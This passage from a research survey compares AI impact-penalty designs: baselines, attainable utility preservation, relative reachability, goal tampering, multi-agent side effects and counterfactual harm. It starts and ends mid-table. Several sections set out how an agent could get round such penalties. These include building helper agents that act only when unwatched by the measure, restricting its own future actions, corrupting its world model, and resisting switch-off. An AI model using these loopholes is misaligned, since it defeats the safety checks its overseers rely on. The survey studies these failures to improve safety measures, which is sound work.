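| AUP, initial inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Plain Q-learner | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Each design change caused a failure that one could predict from its definition. The starting-state agent blocked the pallet to keep the world in its starting state. Both agents with the initial inaction baseline returned the vase to the belt. Both agents that counted only losses disabled the switch, because staying on did not count as a loss.

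The agent without a model also disabled the switch, because it had no rollouts. The starting-state agent disabled it because doing so changed its attainable utility only a little. That utility was already high at the start, because the agent could still disable the switch then.

That last result seems to contradict the other study, in which all the starting-state agents left the switch alone. The weights may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues searched for the best weight, while Turner and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.67 but reported that the starting-state agent did leave the switch alone when λ exceeded 1.

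Rollout length made no difference as long as the rollouts covered the relevant events. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five grids too if it used the stepwise baseline and absolute changes. If they were right, the baseline and the treatment of gains would matter more than the choice between states and goals.

Full AUP's perfect record is good evidence that its parts work as intended. It is weaker evidence for the stepwise baseline in general, because neither study included a grid like the open-door example, where the agent should undo something, or one where doing nothing is dangerous.

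### Stepwise or initial inaction

Krakovna and colleagues had favoured the stepwise baseline, but the open-door example led them to recommend initial inaction in 2020. They relied on the task reward to prevent the wrong kind of offsetting. The designer would reward the agent for every step on which the task remains done, instead of once for finishing it. If each step with the vase rescued brings a penalty of 0.5β and a reward of 1, the agent leaves it off the belt as long as β is below 2. They argue that this is reasonable to ask of the designer, because it requires specifying what the agent should do, not the countless things it should leave alone.

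Lindner and colleagues have three objections. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also make it ignore other harm in the states where the task is done. Second, many tasks have no finished state, and the agent earns reward as it goes along. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. The third objection seems the most serious, since penalties on gains were supposed to remove that incentive.

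Vika also proposes a hybrid, in which the initial inaction baseline restarts whenever the agent receives a task reward. This handles both standard examples. On the belt, the reward for rescuing the vase restarts the baseline, which now includes the intact vase, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. On the way to the store, the agent receives no reward until the end, so the door is still closed in the baseline. But the hybrid depends on rewards being rare. If the designer gave the agent a small reward for leaving the house, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the agent would again have no reason to close it.

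Naiff and Goel suggest a limited window, in which the agent chooses a policy for the next τ steps and compares it with doing nothing for those steps. A window of three steps is long enough for the shopper to open the door, close it and reach the store, so the shopper has a reason to close it. The agent also has no reason to undo things it did long ago. Undoing them could do serious harm if people have since made decisions that rely on them. But the agent may still put a rescued vase back within the window, and damage that appears after the window closes is not penalised.

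Lindner and colleagues suggest a more ambitious approach that uses a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would have to leave alone whatever reaching its goal causes, and could undo everything else. This matches the distinction between the vase and the door, but it requires such a graph and a task with a definite goal state. They do not know how to extend it to other tasks.

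The stepwise baseline also fits standard learning algorithms better, because they assume that the reward does not depend on history. It depends only on the previous state, whereas the initial inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed since the start. To work around this for initial inaction, Vika suggests sampling a single baseline state from the inaction rollout, or applying one penalty at the beginning for the whole plan. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts the stepwise baseline, because it does not penalise one action repeatedly and does not penalise inaction.

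### What counts as doing nothing

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless, or at least a sensible standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where a no-op at any moment makes the car leave the road and crash. With the stepwise baseline, the agent can spill coffee all over the car without penalty, because the crash would have done far more damage. If the penalty counts absolute changes, the agent is even penalized for staying on the road, because steering preserves many abilities that the crash would have destroyed.

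The initial inaction baseline does not always help. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over the wheel from a person when the car is already moving, in which case this baseline also begins with a crash. Following the road would be a better default, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. In the comments under Vika's post, Turner suggested training a less capable policy to represent what normally happens and using that as the default. He also considered comparing each outcome with the current state, but that would heavily penalize an agent that is currently on for letting anyone switch it off.

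In a grid world, the no-op is one of the listed actions, and Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A real robot has no single action that counts as doing nothing. If it is carrying a tray, it could do nothing by standing still or by cutting the power to its motors, but cutting the power would drop the tray. Standing still can also have effects, such as blocking a doorway.

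*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) avoids the problem by modelling the agent's absence separately from its actions. The model has transition probabilities for each action and a further set, P_∅, for a world in which nobody deploys the agent and people carry on with their lives. The expected value of that world under the designer's true preferences is the threshold between a beneficial agent and a detrimental one. This is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's blocked signal. P_∅ makes the baseline formally well defined, but somebody still has to predict what would happen without the agent.

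*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) considers agents that work with software tools, and compares each action with a safe default for that kind of action instead of with inaction. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is logging the proposed change. A contract fixes these defaults in advance, so that the operator can't pick whichever gives an action the smallest penalty. The penalty is based on the difference in risk between the action and the default, assuming that the agent follows the same fixed policy afterwards in both cases. This avoids the jumping robot's problem, since the policy can include a landing.

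The open door remains a problem, though. Suppose an agent opens a network port to install an update. Chen's scheme penalizes the agent for opening the port, but leaving it open adds no further penalty, and closing it doesn't reduce the penalty because the scheme gives no credit for reducing risk.

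## Impact penalties, expected utility and helper agents

An expected-utility maximiser assigns a fixed utility to each outcome and uses probabilities only to average those utilities. Some impact penalties fit this model because they amount to a new utility function. Others, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's, depend on the probabilities themselves, and an agent with such a penalty can have preferences that no expected-utility maximiser could have.

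### A preference for coin tosses

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms ranks its options by expected utility. Under the relevant axiom here, independence, an agent that finds option A at least as good as option B must also find "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever p and C are. The chance of getting C is the same either way, so it should not affect the choice. An agent that is indifferent between A and B must therefore also be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss between the two.

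A penalty on whole probability distributions violates this axiom. Suppose that a river will flood either its east bank (outcome w1) or its west bank (w2), each with probability 0.5 if nobody switches the agent on. Act A makes sure of w1 and act B makes sure of w2. Let the impact be the largest change in the probability of any outcome:

| Choice | Probability of w1 | Probability of w2 | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
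| Act A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Act B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the task reward is the same in every case, A and B each score −0.5μ and the toss scores 0, so the agent is indifferent between A and B but prefers the toss to both. Kullback–Leibler divergence has a similar effect, because the divergence of a mix of two acts is never more than the average of their divergences and is often less.

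No utility function could reproduce this penalty. It would have to assign a fixed penalty to each flood, and the penalty for the toss would be the average of the two. For the agent to incur no penalty when it leaves the odds alone, the two must add up to zero. Then either both are zero, and the agent can choose who gets flooded without penalty, or one is negative, and the agent is rewarded for causing that flood. Naiff and Goel's example of a measure compares individual outcomes and then averages, so it satisfies independence. But if the baseline flood is a separate random draw, the measure assigns an impact of 0.5 to A, to B, to the toss and even to doing nothing. An impact measure that ignores chance events but penalises an agent for steering them must therefore violate independence.

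### After the coin has landed

Suppose that a flood on the east bank adds 0.1 to the task reward, and let μ be 1. Act A scores 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, act B scores −0.5 and the coin toss scores 0.05. The agent therefore tosses the coin, and the result is B.

If the agent now recalculates the penalty against the original odds, B still scores −0.5 and another toss still scores 0.05, so it keeps tossing for as long as it can. If it can toss only once, it chooses A however the coin lands, because −0.4 is better than −0.5. The original plan then always produces A, with the impact the agent meant to avoid. An agent that foresees this would give up as much as 0.45 of reward for a machine that carries out the result of the toss without letting the agent reconsider.

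Preferring a coin toss can be reasonable. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer a toss to giving the sweet to either child outright, and will then hand it to the winner without tossing again, because the loser has had a fair chance. An agent could do the same by scoring its whole plan once, at the start, and sticking to it. But the penalty then applies to the plan as a whole, and standard reinforcement learning can't handle such a penalty directly because it builds up a plan's value from rewards for single steps.

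### Penalties charged step by step

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) avoids this problem because its penalty depends only on the current state and action. Turner and colleagues point out that the penalised reward defines a new Markov decision process. The agent is then an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and the policy that is best from the start remains best from every state the agent reaches by following it. If the agent privately tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its expected penalty is the average of their penalties, so it gains nothing by tossing.

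With the initial inaction baseline, the penalty also depends on how much time has passed, so the state has to be enlarged. In a deterministic world, adding a clock is enough, since the baseline at time t is then one definite state. In a world with chance events, as Naiff and Goel note, the baseline state is random. A clock still suffices if the penalty uses only the probabilities of the baseline states. If the designers want the same chance events in both worlds, the agent has to keep track of the actual state s and the baseline state s′ together:

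(s, s′) → (f(s, a, e), f(s′, ∅, e)),

where e is the chance event and f gives the next state. This squares the number of states. Dynamic programming works again on the larger process, but the agent can never observe s′ and has to rely on its model.

### Paying to lose an option

In an ordinary decision process, losing an option never helps an agent, because it can leave the option unused. If an agent gives up reward to restrict its later choices, its present and later selves in some sense conflict. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong shows that an agent with an AUP penalty can have a reason to restrict itself in this way.

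For example, suppose a robot's task is to walk eight steps along a corridor to a blue button. A red button is one step south of the corridor's halfway point, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for reaching the red button for the first time. With γ = 0.9, the robot's attainable utility is 0.9^5 = 0.59 at the start, 0.9 at the halfway point and 0.59 again at the end. The stepwise baseline penalises every rise and fall in this utility. If we compare the states after each step and add up the penalties without discounting, the total penalty for the walk is 0.62.

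Now suppose the robot can first jam its own steering, instantly, so that it can't turn south for the next twelve steps. The soonest it could reach the red button is then thirteen steps away, which lowers the attainable utility to 0.25 and incurs a penalty of 0.34. Walking now adds no penalty, because the jammed steering is what would delay the robot in reaching the red button, whether it walks or waits. Jamming the steering therefore reduces the robot's total penalty by 0.28, even though it only blocks a turn the robot never intended to make.

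If a modeller treats the jammed steering as part of the state, the penalised reward is again a fixed function of the state and action. Strictly speaking, the agent is then consistent, but it still jams its steering. Attainable utility is a maximum over the agent's own future actions, so the agent can change the penalty by changing which actions will be available to it. Other baselines can also create this incentive. A penalty based on a list of physical variables doesn't, unless restricting the agent's actions changes one of those variables.

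### Would the agent keep its penalty?

Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an agent that can rewrite itself would not keep an impact penalty. They claim that any goal that is not a utility function is unstable, meaning an agent with such a goal will try to change it.

The river example partly supports Armstrong and Levinstein. An agent that recalculates its penalty after every toss has a reason to turn itself into one that obeys the coin. But an agent that scores its whole plan from the standpoint of the start has no such reason, although its goal isn't a utility function either. The corridor robot does have a reason to tamper with itself, although its penalised reward defines an ordinary decision process. Their claim is therefore too broad. The instability arises when the agent can improve its score by changing how it will later calculate or choose. They acknowledge in a footnote that even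 utility functions can be unstable, though they expect nearly all natural ones to be stable.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) formally tests whether a goal gives an agent an incentive for "goal tampering". The test supposes that the value of every future with a changed goal is capped at its value with the goal unchanged, so the agent could never gain by changing its goal. If this cap would alter which actions are best, the goal encourages tampering. Hudson then considers agents that learned their goal only in situations where the goal stayed the same, and so may have learned something that differs from it once the goal changes. If the agent has enough ways to alter its goal, the only goals that remain safe under all such errors are those where the agent looks only one step ahead and its reward depends on the state and action but not on the result. The AUP reward depends only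 on the state and action, but an AUP agent looks more than one step ahead. By this standard, a goal is not safe from tampering just because it is a utility function.

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an agent committed to low impact should make sure that its future versions have at least as little impact, but they don't find this fully reassuring, because the agent calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates. If the program defines those estimates as the output of a particular box, the agent can alter the box. Even a change in how information is processed before it reaches the estimator might change what the penalty means. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to corrupt one's own world model is stronger than the incentive to tamper with rewards, because a model that wrongly predicts low impact also frees the agent to pursue its goal in the real world.

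### The helper-agent objection

An agent can build a second agent instead of changing itself. Researchers call the second agent a subagent, and "helper agent" is a plainer name for it. Relative reachability and AUP are "indexical" measures, meaning they refer to what one particular agent can do. Armstrong objects that they leave out abilities the agent gives to others.

In his example, a robot starts eight squares from a red button, which again defines the auxiliary reward. The short way to the goal passes beside the button, and the long way stays at least eight squares from it. Suppose the penalty counts gains in ability over the initial inaction baseline, with γ = 0.9. Next to the button, the robot's attainable utility would be 0.9 instead of 0.9^8 = 0.43, so the short way brings a penalty of 0.47 at that point. If the robot stays eight squares away and sends a helper past the button, the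 robot's attainable utility is still 0.43 and the penalty is zero.

The robot can also avoid a penalty for building the helper. It assembles the helper without legs and programs it to stand still until it sees that the robot is not pursuing the auxiliary reward. The robot attaches the legs last. Attainable utility is what the robot would get if it did pursue that reward, and in that case the helper would not move. Because the robot actually does something else, the helper is free to act.

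However, the robot escapes the penalty only if the helper does not obey it. If the robot could get the red button pressed by shouting "go south", that ability would count as the robot's own. The robot therefore has to give up some control, but this does little to make the people nearby safer.

### Why limits on losses survive

Three quantities show which limits a helper can get round. For one auxiliary reward and a state s, let V_actual be the expected reward under what the two machines will really do. Let V_agent be the most the agent could get by changing its own behaviour, with the helper responding as programmed. Let V_pair be the most the two could get if both pursued that reward. Then

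V_actual(s) ≤ V_agent(s) ≤ V_pair(s),

because each step to the right allows at least as many choices.

A penalty on losses keeps V_agent from falling far below the baseline. V_pair is at least as large as V_agent, so the pair can't lose much ability either. A penalty on gains keeps V_agent from rising far above the baseline, which also limits V_actual but not V_pair. This penalty therefore no longer prevents the pair from becoming able to do something, only from doing it.

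Armstrong illustrates the limit on losses with a robot that must give its own legs to the helper it builds. If the helper is independent and stays away from the red button, the robot can no longer get the button pressed, so its attainable utility drops to zero and it incurs a penalty. The robot can avoid the penalty by building a helper that obeys orders, but it then keeps the ability to get the button pressed, which the penalty was meant to preserve.

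Relative reachability therefore fares better than AUP, which was partly meant to stop an agent from gaining power. But Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful agent has so many actions available that it can do a great deal of damage and still be able to reach its goals. A helper that allows the agent to gain that power indirectly weakens the reachability measure too.

With the stepwise baseline, helpers undermine every measure unless the penalty uses rollouts. Once the helper exists, the agent takes the no-op forever. In a deterministic world the actual state and the baseline are then identical, and the penalty is zero whatever the helper does:

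| Measure | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline without rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| List of physical variables | still counts the helper's effects | zero once the agent stops acting |
| Relative reachability | still limits losses of ability | zero once the agent stops acting |
| Attainable utility | limits losses, but not the pair's gains | zero once the agent stops acting |

### Rollouts and Turner's replies

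Armstrong set out the stepwise result in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020). In the comments, Krakovna replied that without rollouts this baseline misses all delayed effects, with or without a helper, and that a rollout would include what the helper does. The designer can also use an auxiliary reward that counts an event regardless of who causes it, such as a reward for reaching any state except the one before the helper existed. The two rollouts then differ, so the agent receives a penalty for building the helper.

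Armstrong answered that a rollout in effect gives the agent an initial inaction baseline that begins when it builds the helper, so the pair's ability can still grow. He added that showing there is some penalty isn't enough, because the designer sets the penalty's weight low enough for the agent to do something useful, and a helper with fine control over events might incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the task.

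Turner tried to close the loophole by using the task reward as the auxiliary reward. An agent builds a powerful helper because the helper improves its prospects for the task. If the penalty measures those same prospects, the improvement should show up. In one version, the penalty is

λ · max( V(after the action) − V(after a no-op), 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) ),

where V and Q are the best attainable values for the task. The denominator is what the agent loses by waiting one step, so the penalty does not shrink as the agent grows more capable.

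Armstrong also found a way around this version. Suppose the helper is programmed to waste its first turn if the agent finishes it on time, and to start at once if the agent finishes it a turn late. The expected task reward is then the same whether the agent keeps building or pauses for a step, so the penalty for building is zero at every turn. Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that an agent can undermine AUP if it can add arbitrary restrictions to its own future actions, which is also why the robot has an incentive to jam its steering.

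Krakovna had a different objection, that using the task reward stops the penalty from measuring side effects. An AI that designs viruses would be penalised for reading a biology textbook, because that makes it better at its job, but not for releasing a virus that causes a pandemic, if the pandemic doesn't help it design more viruses. The penalty then seems to measure power but miss nearly everything else it was meant to capture.

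### Measures not tied to one agent

The obvious repair is to count the helper's abilities along with the agent's, but this requires defining a helper, and Armstrong doubts that a satisfactory definition exists. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if a boulder rolling past the red button decided to turn south. A simple helper may have no more choice than the boulder, since its program fixes its path just as momentum fixes the boulder's.

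A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested removing the comparison with the no-op, but noted that the agent would then have an incentive to stop any person from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal. The penalty doesn't distinguish people from helper agents. The commenter compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, and expected that a robust measure would need details specific to its environment. Turner replied that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that the question of responsibility was a distraction. That evidence has little bearing on helpers, though, because neither Turner's five grids nor the SafeLife tests were designed to let an agent build one.

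An impact measure based on a list of physical variables doesn't need to determine who is able to do what. With the initial inaction baseline, a flooded street counts the same whether the agent or its helper flooded it. However, such a measure doesn't penalise what has merely become possible, so a helper can quietly gather power without penalty until a listed variable changes or the agent predicts that it will.

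More recent work explicitly models the creation of agents. In the multi-step version of Nayebi's framework, "spawn" is one of the agent's actions, the state includes descriptions of all active helpers, and every helper inherits its maker's safety values. Hudson penalises the creation of any agent that would resist correction or build others that do, with a penalty larger than any possible gain in the task. But Hudson assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, and says that a full definition is beyond the work's scope. The list could include training a neural network on an unsafe goal, but probably not persuading a person to do the job, which Naiff and Goel mention as another way for an agent to get round the penalty.

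### Many small impacts

Independent agents can together have a large impact even if none of them builds a helper. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a case in which this would be useful. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice outputs the horizontal coordinate and cares only about the world in which Bob is off, where the laser misses anyway. Bob outputs the vertical coordinate and likewise ignores worlds in which Alice is on. Each calculates that its own impact is low, and together they save the planet. The scheme fails if they are robots that can see each other, because each must then act as if the other were off while seeing that it is on.

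Unwanted effects can add up in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch, not a general solution. Indifference may stop the AIs from relying on one another to do damage, but it doesn't stop their effects from adding up, since the laser also depends on it to work.

For example, suppose a hundred farm robots each draw 1% of a reservoir, and the town runs short if they take more than half. If the other 99 robots are off, the town has enough water whether or not one robot draws its share, and if they are on, the town runs short either way. A penalty for changing whether the town runs short is therefore zero for every robot, whether the baseline has the other 99 on or off. The penalty captures the damage only if the baseline has all hundred robots off.

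*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) noted that existing work had studied the side effects of single agents, and suggested that in a group, one agent might be able to reverse what another had done. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) considers warehouse robots that block a narrow corridor when several move large shelves through it at once. The robots receive a joint penalty, and a "blame resolver" divides it among them by working out what would have happened if each had acted differently. Each robot then learns from its own share. The method depends on which alternatives the resolver considers. If it changed only one agent's behaviour at a time, it would assign no blame for the empty reservoir. Somebody must also supply the joint penalty, because the robots start without knowing which effects are harmful.

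## Side effects as losses to other people and agents

If a tall robot puts a tool away on a high shelf, the robot can still fetch it, but a shorter person may no longer be able to use it. Measures based on relative reachability and attainable utility change little in this case, because both track the robot's own options. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar case as a reason to measure how an action affects what others can do.

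### Other agents' prospects

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add the prospects of others to the agent's own reward. In their basic setting, the agent finishes its task before anyone else acts. V(s) is the total reward that another agent can expect from state s onward. The designer may not know who will come next or what they will want, so there is a set of such value functions, each with a probability P(V). On the step from s to s′ that ends the task, the agent receives

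α₁ · r(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′),

and on every earlier step it receives only the first term. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set the weights of its own reward and of everyone else's.

In the vase room, suppose the owner's value is 1 if the vase is whole at the end and 0 if it is broken. With α₁ = 1, going straight across is worth 0.9 and going round is worth 0.81 × (1 + 0.9α₂), so the robot goes round once α₂ exceeds about 0.12. Like a value learner, the robot breaks the vase if the owner doesn't care about it, and it earns a bonus for breaking the vase if the owner dislikes it. The robot can't avoid the penalty by having a helper agent break the vase, as long as V accounts for what the helper will do, because the owner loses the vase whichever machine breaks it.

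The formula rewards the agent for helping others as well as for not harming them. A designer who only wants to prevent losses can replace V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s_0)), so that an improvement on the starting state earns nothing extra. Another variant uses only the lowest V(s′) in the set, to guard against rare disasters. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doll that several agents want to play with in turn. The acting agent moves the doll closer to most of them under the original formula, and closer to the one furthest away under the worst-case formula. Under the loss-only formula, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make things worse for one of them.

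In one experiment, two agents at work at the same time each need the only key to a factory. Here the caring agent receives a share α₂ of the other's reward at every step:

| α₂ | What the caring agent does | Its own reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

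Returning the key makes the first agent lose 1 and spares the second a loss of 90, so the first threshold is 1/90. Above 1, the first agent only takes on a loss of 8 that the other agent would otherwise bear.

The basic formula can also discourage an agent from finishing its task. If the others' prospects are negative, the agent is penalized for them only when its task ends, so it may do best by never ending it. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if γ = 1, the agent's reward is negative at every step, and some policy always ends the task.

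They leave open where a realistic set of value functions would come from, which is a value learning problem. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) had avoided this problem by having the agent work out what reward it would get in the other agent's place. That works only if the two agents want similar things.

### Goals left open to others

Klassen and colleagues work with symbolic planning, in which a state is a list of facts and a plan is a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. The simplest side effect in this setting is any fact that the plan changes without the goal requiring it. Their more important definition concerns other agents. Let δ(s_0, π) be the state after the agent has carried out plan π. The plan has a goal side effect on agent i, with respect to goal G, if

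- agent i could have achieved G from s_0, and
- agent i cannot achieve G from δ(s_0, π).

The score of a plan is the total weight of the goals it puts out of reach:

Σ w(G, i) · 1[agent i cannot achieve G from δ(s_0, π)],

where the sum runs over a list of goals and agents, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If w(G, i) is the probability that agent i will act next and pursue G, the plan with the lowest score is the one least likely to block whoever comes next.

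Klassen and colleagues also define a policy side effect, which occurs when another agent's existing way of reaching a goal no longer works, even if a different way would. In their example, a truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter those squares. If the truck takes its direct route, a beaver can't reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon can't reach a fountain, which gives a score of 3. The truck can clean up to three squares, and one plan that includes cleaning lowers the score to 1. Under that plan, the raccoon can still reach the fountain, but not by its intended path.

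Their main result is that an ordinary planner can find the best plan. They extend the planning problem so that, once the agent has reached its goal, the planner must go through the listed goals in turn. For each one, it either shows that the other agent can still reach that goal, which adds nothing to the solution's total, or adds the goal's weight to the total. They prove that the solutions with the lowest total correspond exactly to the plans with the lowest score.

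On 12 test problems, ordinary plans blocked at least one goal in five, while plans chosen using this score did so only in the truck problem. Minimising the number of changed facts was less reliable. In the truck problem it reduced the changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three animal goals, and in another problem it reduced them from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. However, protecting goals makes planning slower, and the truck problem took 38 seconds instead of half a second. The score also does not count goals that become much harder to reach but remain possible, and it covers only what others can do immediately afterwards, not sequences of later goals.

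### What people are left believing

A robot can leave every goal achievable and still cause trouble, for example by moving the dishes to another cupboard without telling anyone. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines epistemic side effects as changes to anyone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective does not specify. These include false beliefs and ignorance, and can include true beliefs, as when a robot gives away a surprise party.

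A person who can't see everything acts on what they have observed, so the value of a state depends on that history too. Klassen and colleagues write V(h, s) for the person's expected reward when the world is in state s and the person has observed h. When the robot finishes, it receives

α₁ · r(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s′)],

where the average runs over the value functions the person might have. They tested this in a simulated kitchen that a person enters after the robot has left. The numbers show how much reward the person lost:

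| What the person doesn't know | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | Robot that uses V(h, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the dishes are | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Where the utensils are | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Where the dishes are, and looks in only one place | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| That the floor is wet, if the warning sign falls over | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| That the food in an open cupboard has expired | 8 | 8 | 0 |

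The robot that used V(h, s) put everything back where the person expected it, walked round the sign and closed the cupboard. Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand, so the experiment shows only that the reward works when the robot has a good model of the person.

They acknowledge that a false belief counts against the robot only if it lowers the person's expected reward. A further worry is that the same reward would encourage a robot to withhold true information whenever it expected someone to use it badly. In the cupboard example, the robot closes the cupboard to keep the person from learning that there is food inside, because it predicts that the person would eat it.

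### Harm compared with a default action

A person can also end up worse off without the agent having harmed them. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it.

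To express this difference, Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model, which computes each variable from its causes and from chance factors. Changing the action while keeping the chance factors fixed then shows what would have happened to the same patient. If the agent takes action a in context x and the outcome is y, the harm compared with a default action ā is

h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max( 0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) ).

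Here U is the utility of the person affected, and P is the probability that the default action would have led to outcome y*, given what actually happened. The benefit b is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. On average, benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default action.

Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment. If allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated, treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4, while treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3. An agent that maximises U − λh therefore prefers treatment 1 for any λ above 0.

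Penalizing harm differs from penalizing risk. In another example, an AI manages an investment with an uncertain return and can add a guaranteed 10 dollars to it. An agent with a penalty on variance never takes this option, however the penalty is weighted, and at high weights it cancels the investment. An agent with a large enough penalty on harm does take it, because it doesn't count losses that the market would have caused anyway. Richens and colleagues also applied the harm penalty to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit to symptoms by only 2%.

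### What outcome statistics leave out

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it scores only the context, the action and the outcome, as an ordinary reward function does. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that for every factual objective, the way actions produce outcomes could change so that a policy maximising the objective is strictly harmful, even after the agent retrains. The proof assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default, and that the best outcome of any one of these is better for the person than the worst outcome of any other. Maximising U − λh, with λ above 0, never selects a strictly harmful action.

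For example, a designer could make the agent avoid treatment 2 by giving deaths under it a lower score. If the treatments then swapped mechanisms, so that treatment 1 caused the allergic reactions, both would still have a survival rate of 80%. Retraining on survival data would therefore change nothing, and the agent would keep choosing treatment 1, even though it is now the harmful one.

The theorem shows that such a change is possible, not that it is likely. The remedy also requires information that isn't in the survival data, which are the same before and after the swap. Even the figure of 0.1 depends on assuming independence. If everyone with the allergy would have died untreated, treatment 2 causes no harm, and if they would all have recovered, its harm is 0.2. Trials that record only survival can't distinguish these cases.

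### When something else would have done the damage

Suppose a robot knocks over a vase a moment before a cat would have. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would still have been broken, so the formula for h gives zero. An inaction baseline misses the damage for the same reason. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that handling such cases requires a better account of causation than "it would not have happened otherwise".

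In their account, action x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if switching to x′ would have changed o to o′ while some chosen set of other variables kept their actual values. Let u be the person's utility and d a default utility, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. Action x harms the person if

- u(o) < d, and
- for some alternative x′ and some outcome o′ with u(o′) > u(o), x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′.

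The harm is strict if, in addition, x′ would not really have led to something worse than o, with nothing held fixed.

The cat did not actually touch the vase. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the robot's action, the vase survives, so the robot caused the damage and harmed the owner. Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a path-specific version of their formula, which ignores the robot's effect on the cat. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose whichever paths give the desired answer.

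Richens and colleagues reply that if any variable can be held fixed, too much counts as harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning within range of two enemy snipers. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him, even though he would have died either way. The officer's inaction forestalls the first sniper much as the robot forestalls the cat. If the verdicts should differ, the reason seems to be that the robot acted while the officer failed to help, a distinction that is not part of the rule for causation.

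### Failing to help

If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, he is worse off than he would have been with them, but few people would say that she harmed him. Both accounts match this judgment through their choice of default. Richens and colleagues take keeping the clubs as the default action, so the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at Bob's utility without the clubs, so his outcome does not fall below it. If Bob has already paid for the clubs, both defaults change, and Alice harms him by keeping them.

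A default utility and a default action can give different verdicts about harm. Suppose that Eve will rob Bob unless he is holding a golf club. Eve's robbery counts as harm only if the default utility is higher than Bob's utility when he is robbed. But then Alice also harms Bob, because she could have prevented the robbery by giving him a club. Using a separate default action for each person avoids this. Beckers and colleagues give a case that counts against default actions, in which a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero by definition. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the right one here is no treatment.

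The causal account also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse collision. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, it harmed Bob, but not strictly. If it could have alerted him and he would have steered clear, the harm was strict. The harm done by the two treatments also depends on the available options. If each treatment's only alternative is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. If the other treatment is also an option, each harms 16%, the share of patients who die under that treatment and would have survived with another option.

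### Whose losses, against what, and how to add them

Each definition needs information about people that a count of broken objects does not, which bears on whether a value-free definition is possible:

| Definition | Whose losses count | Compared with | How losses combine |
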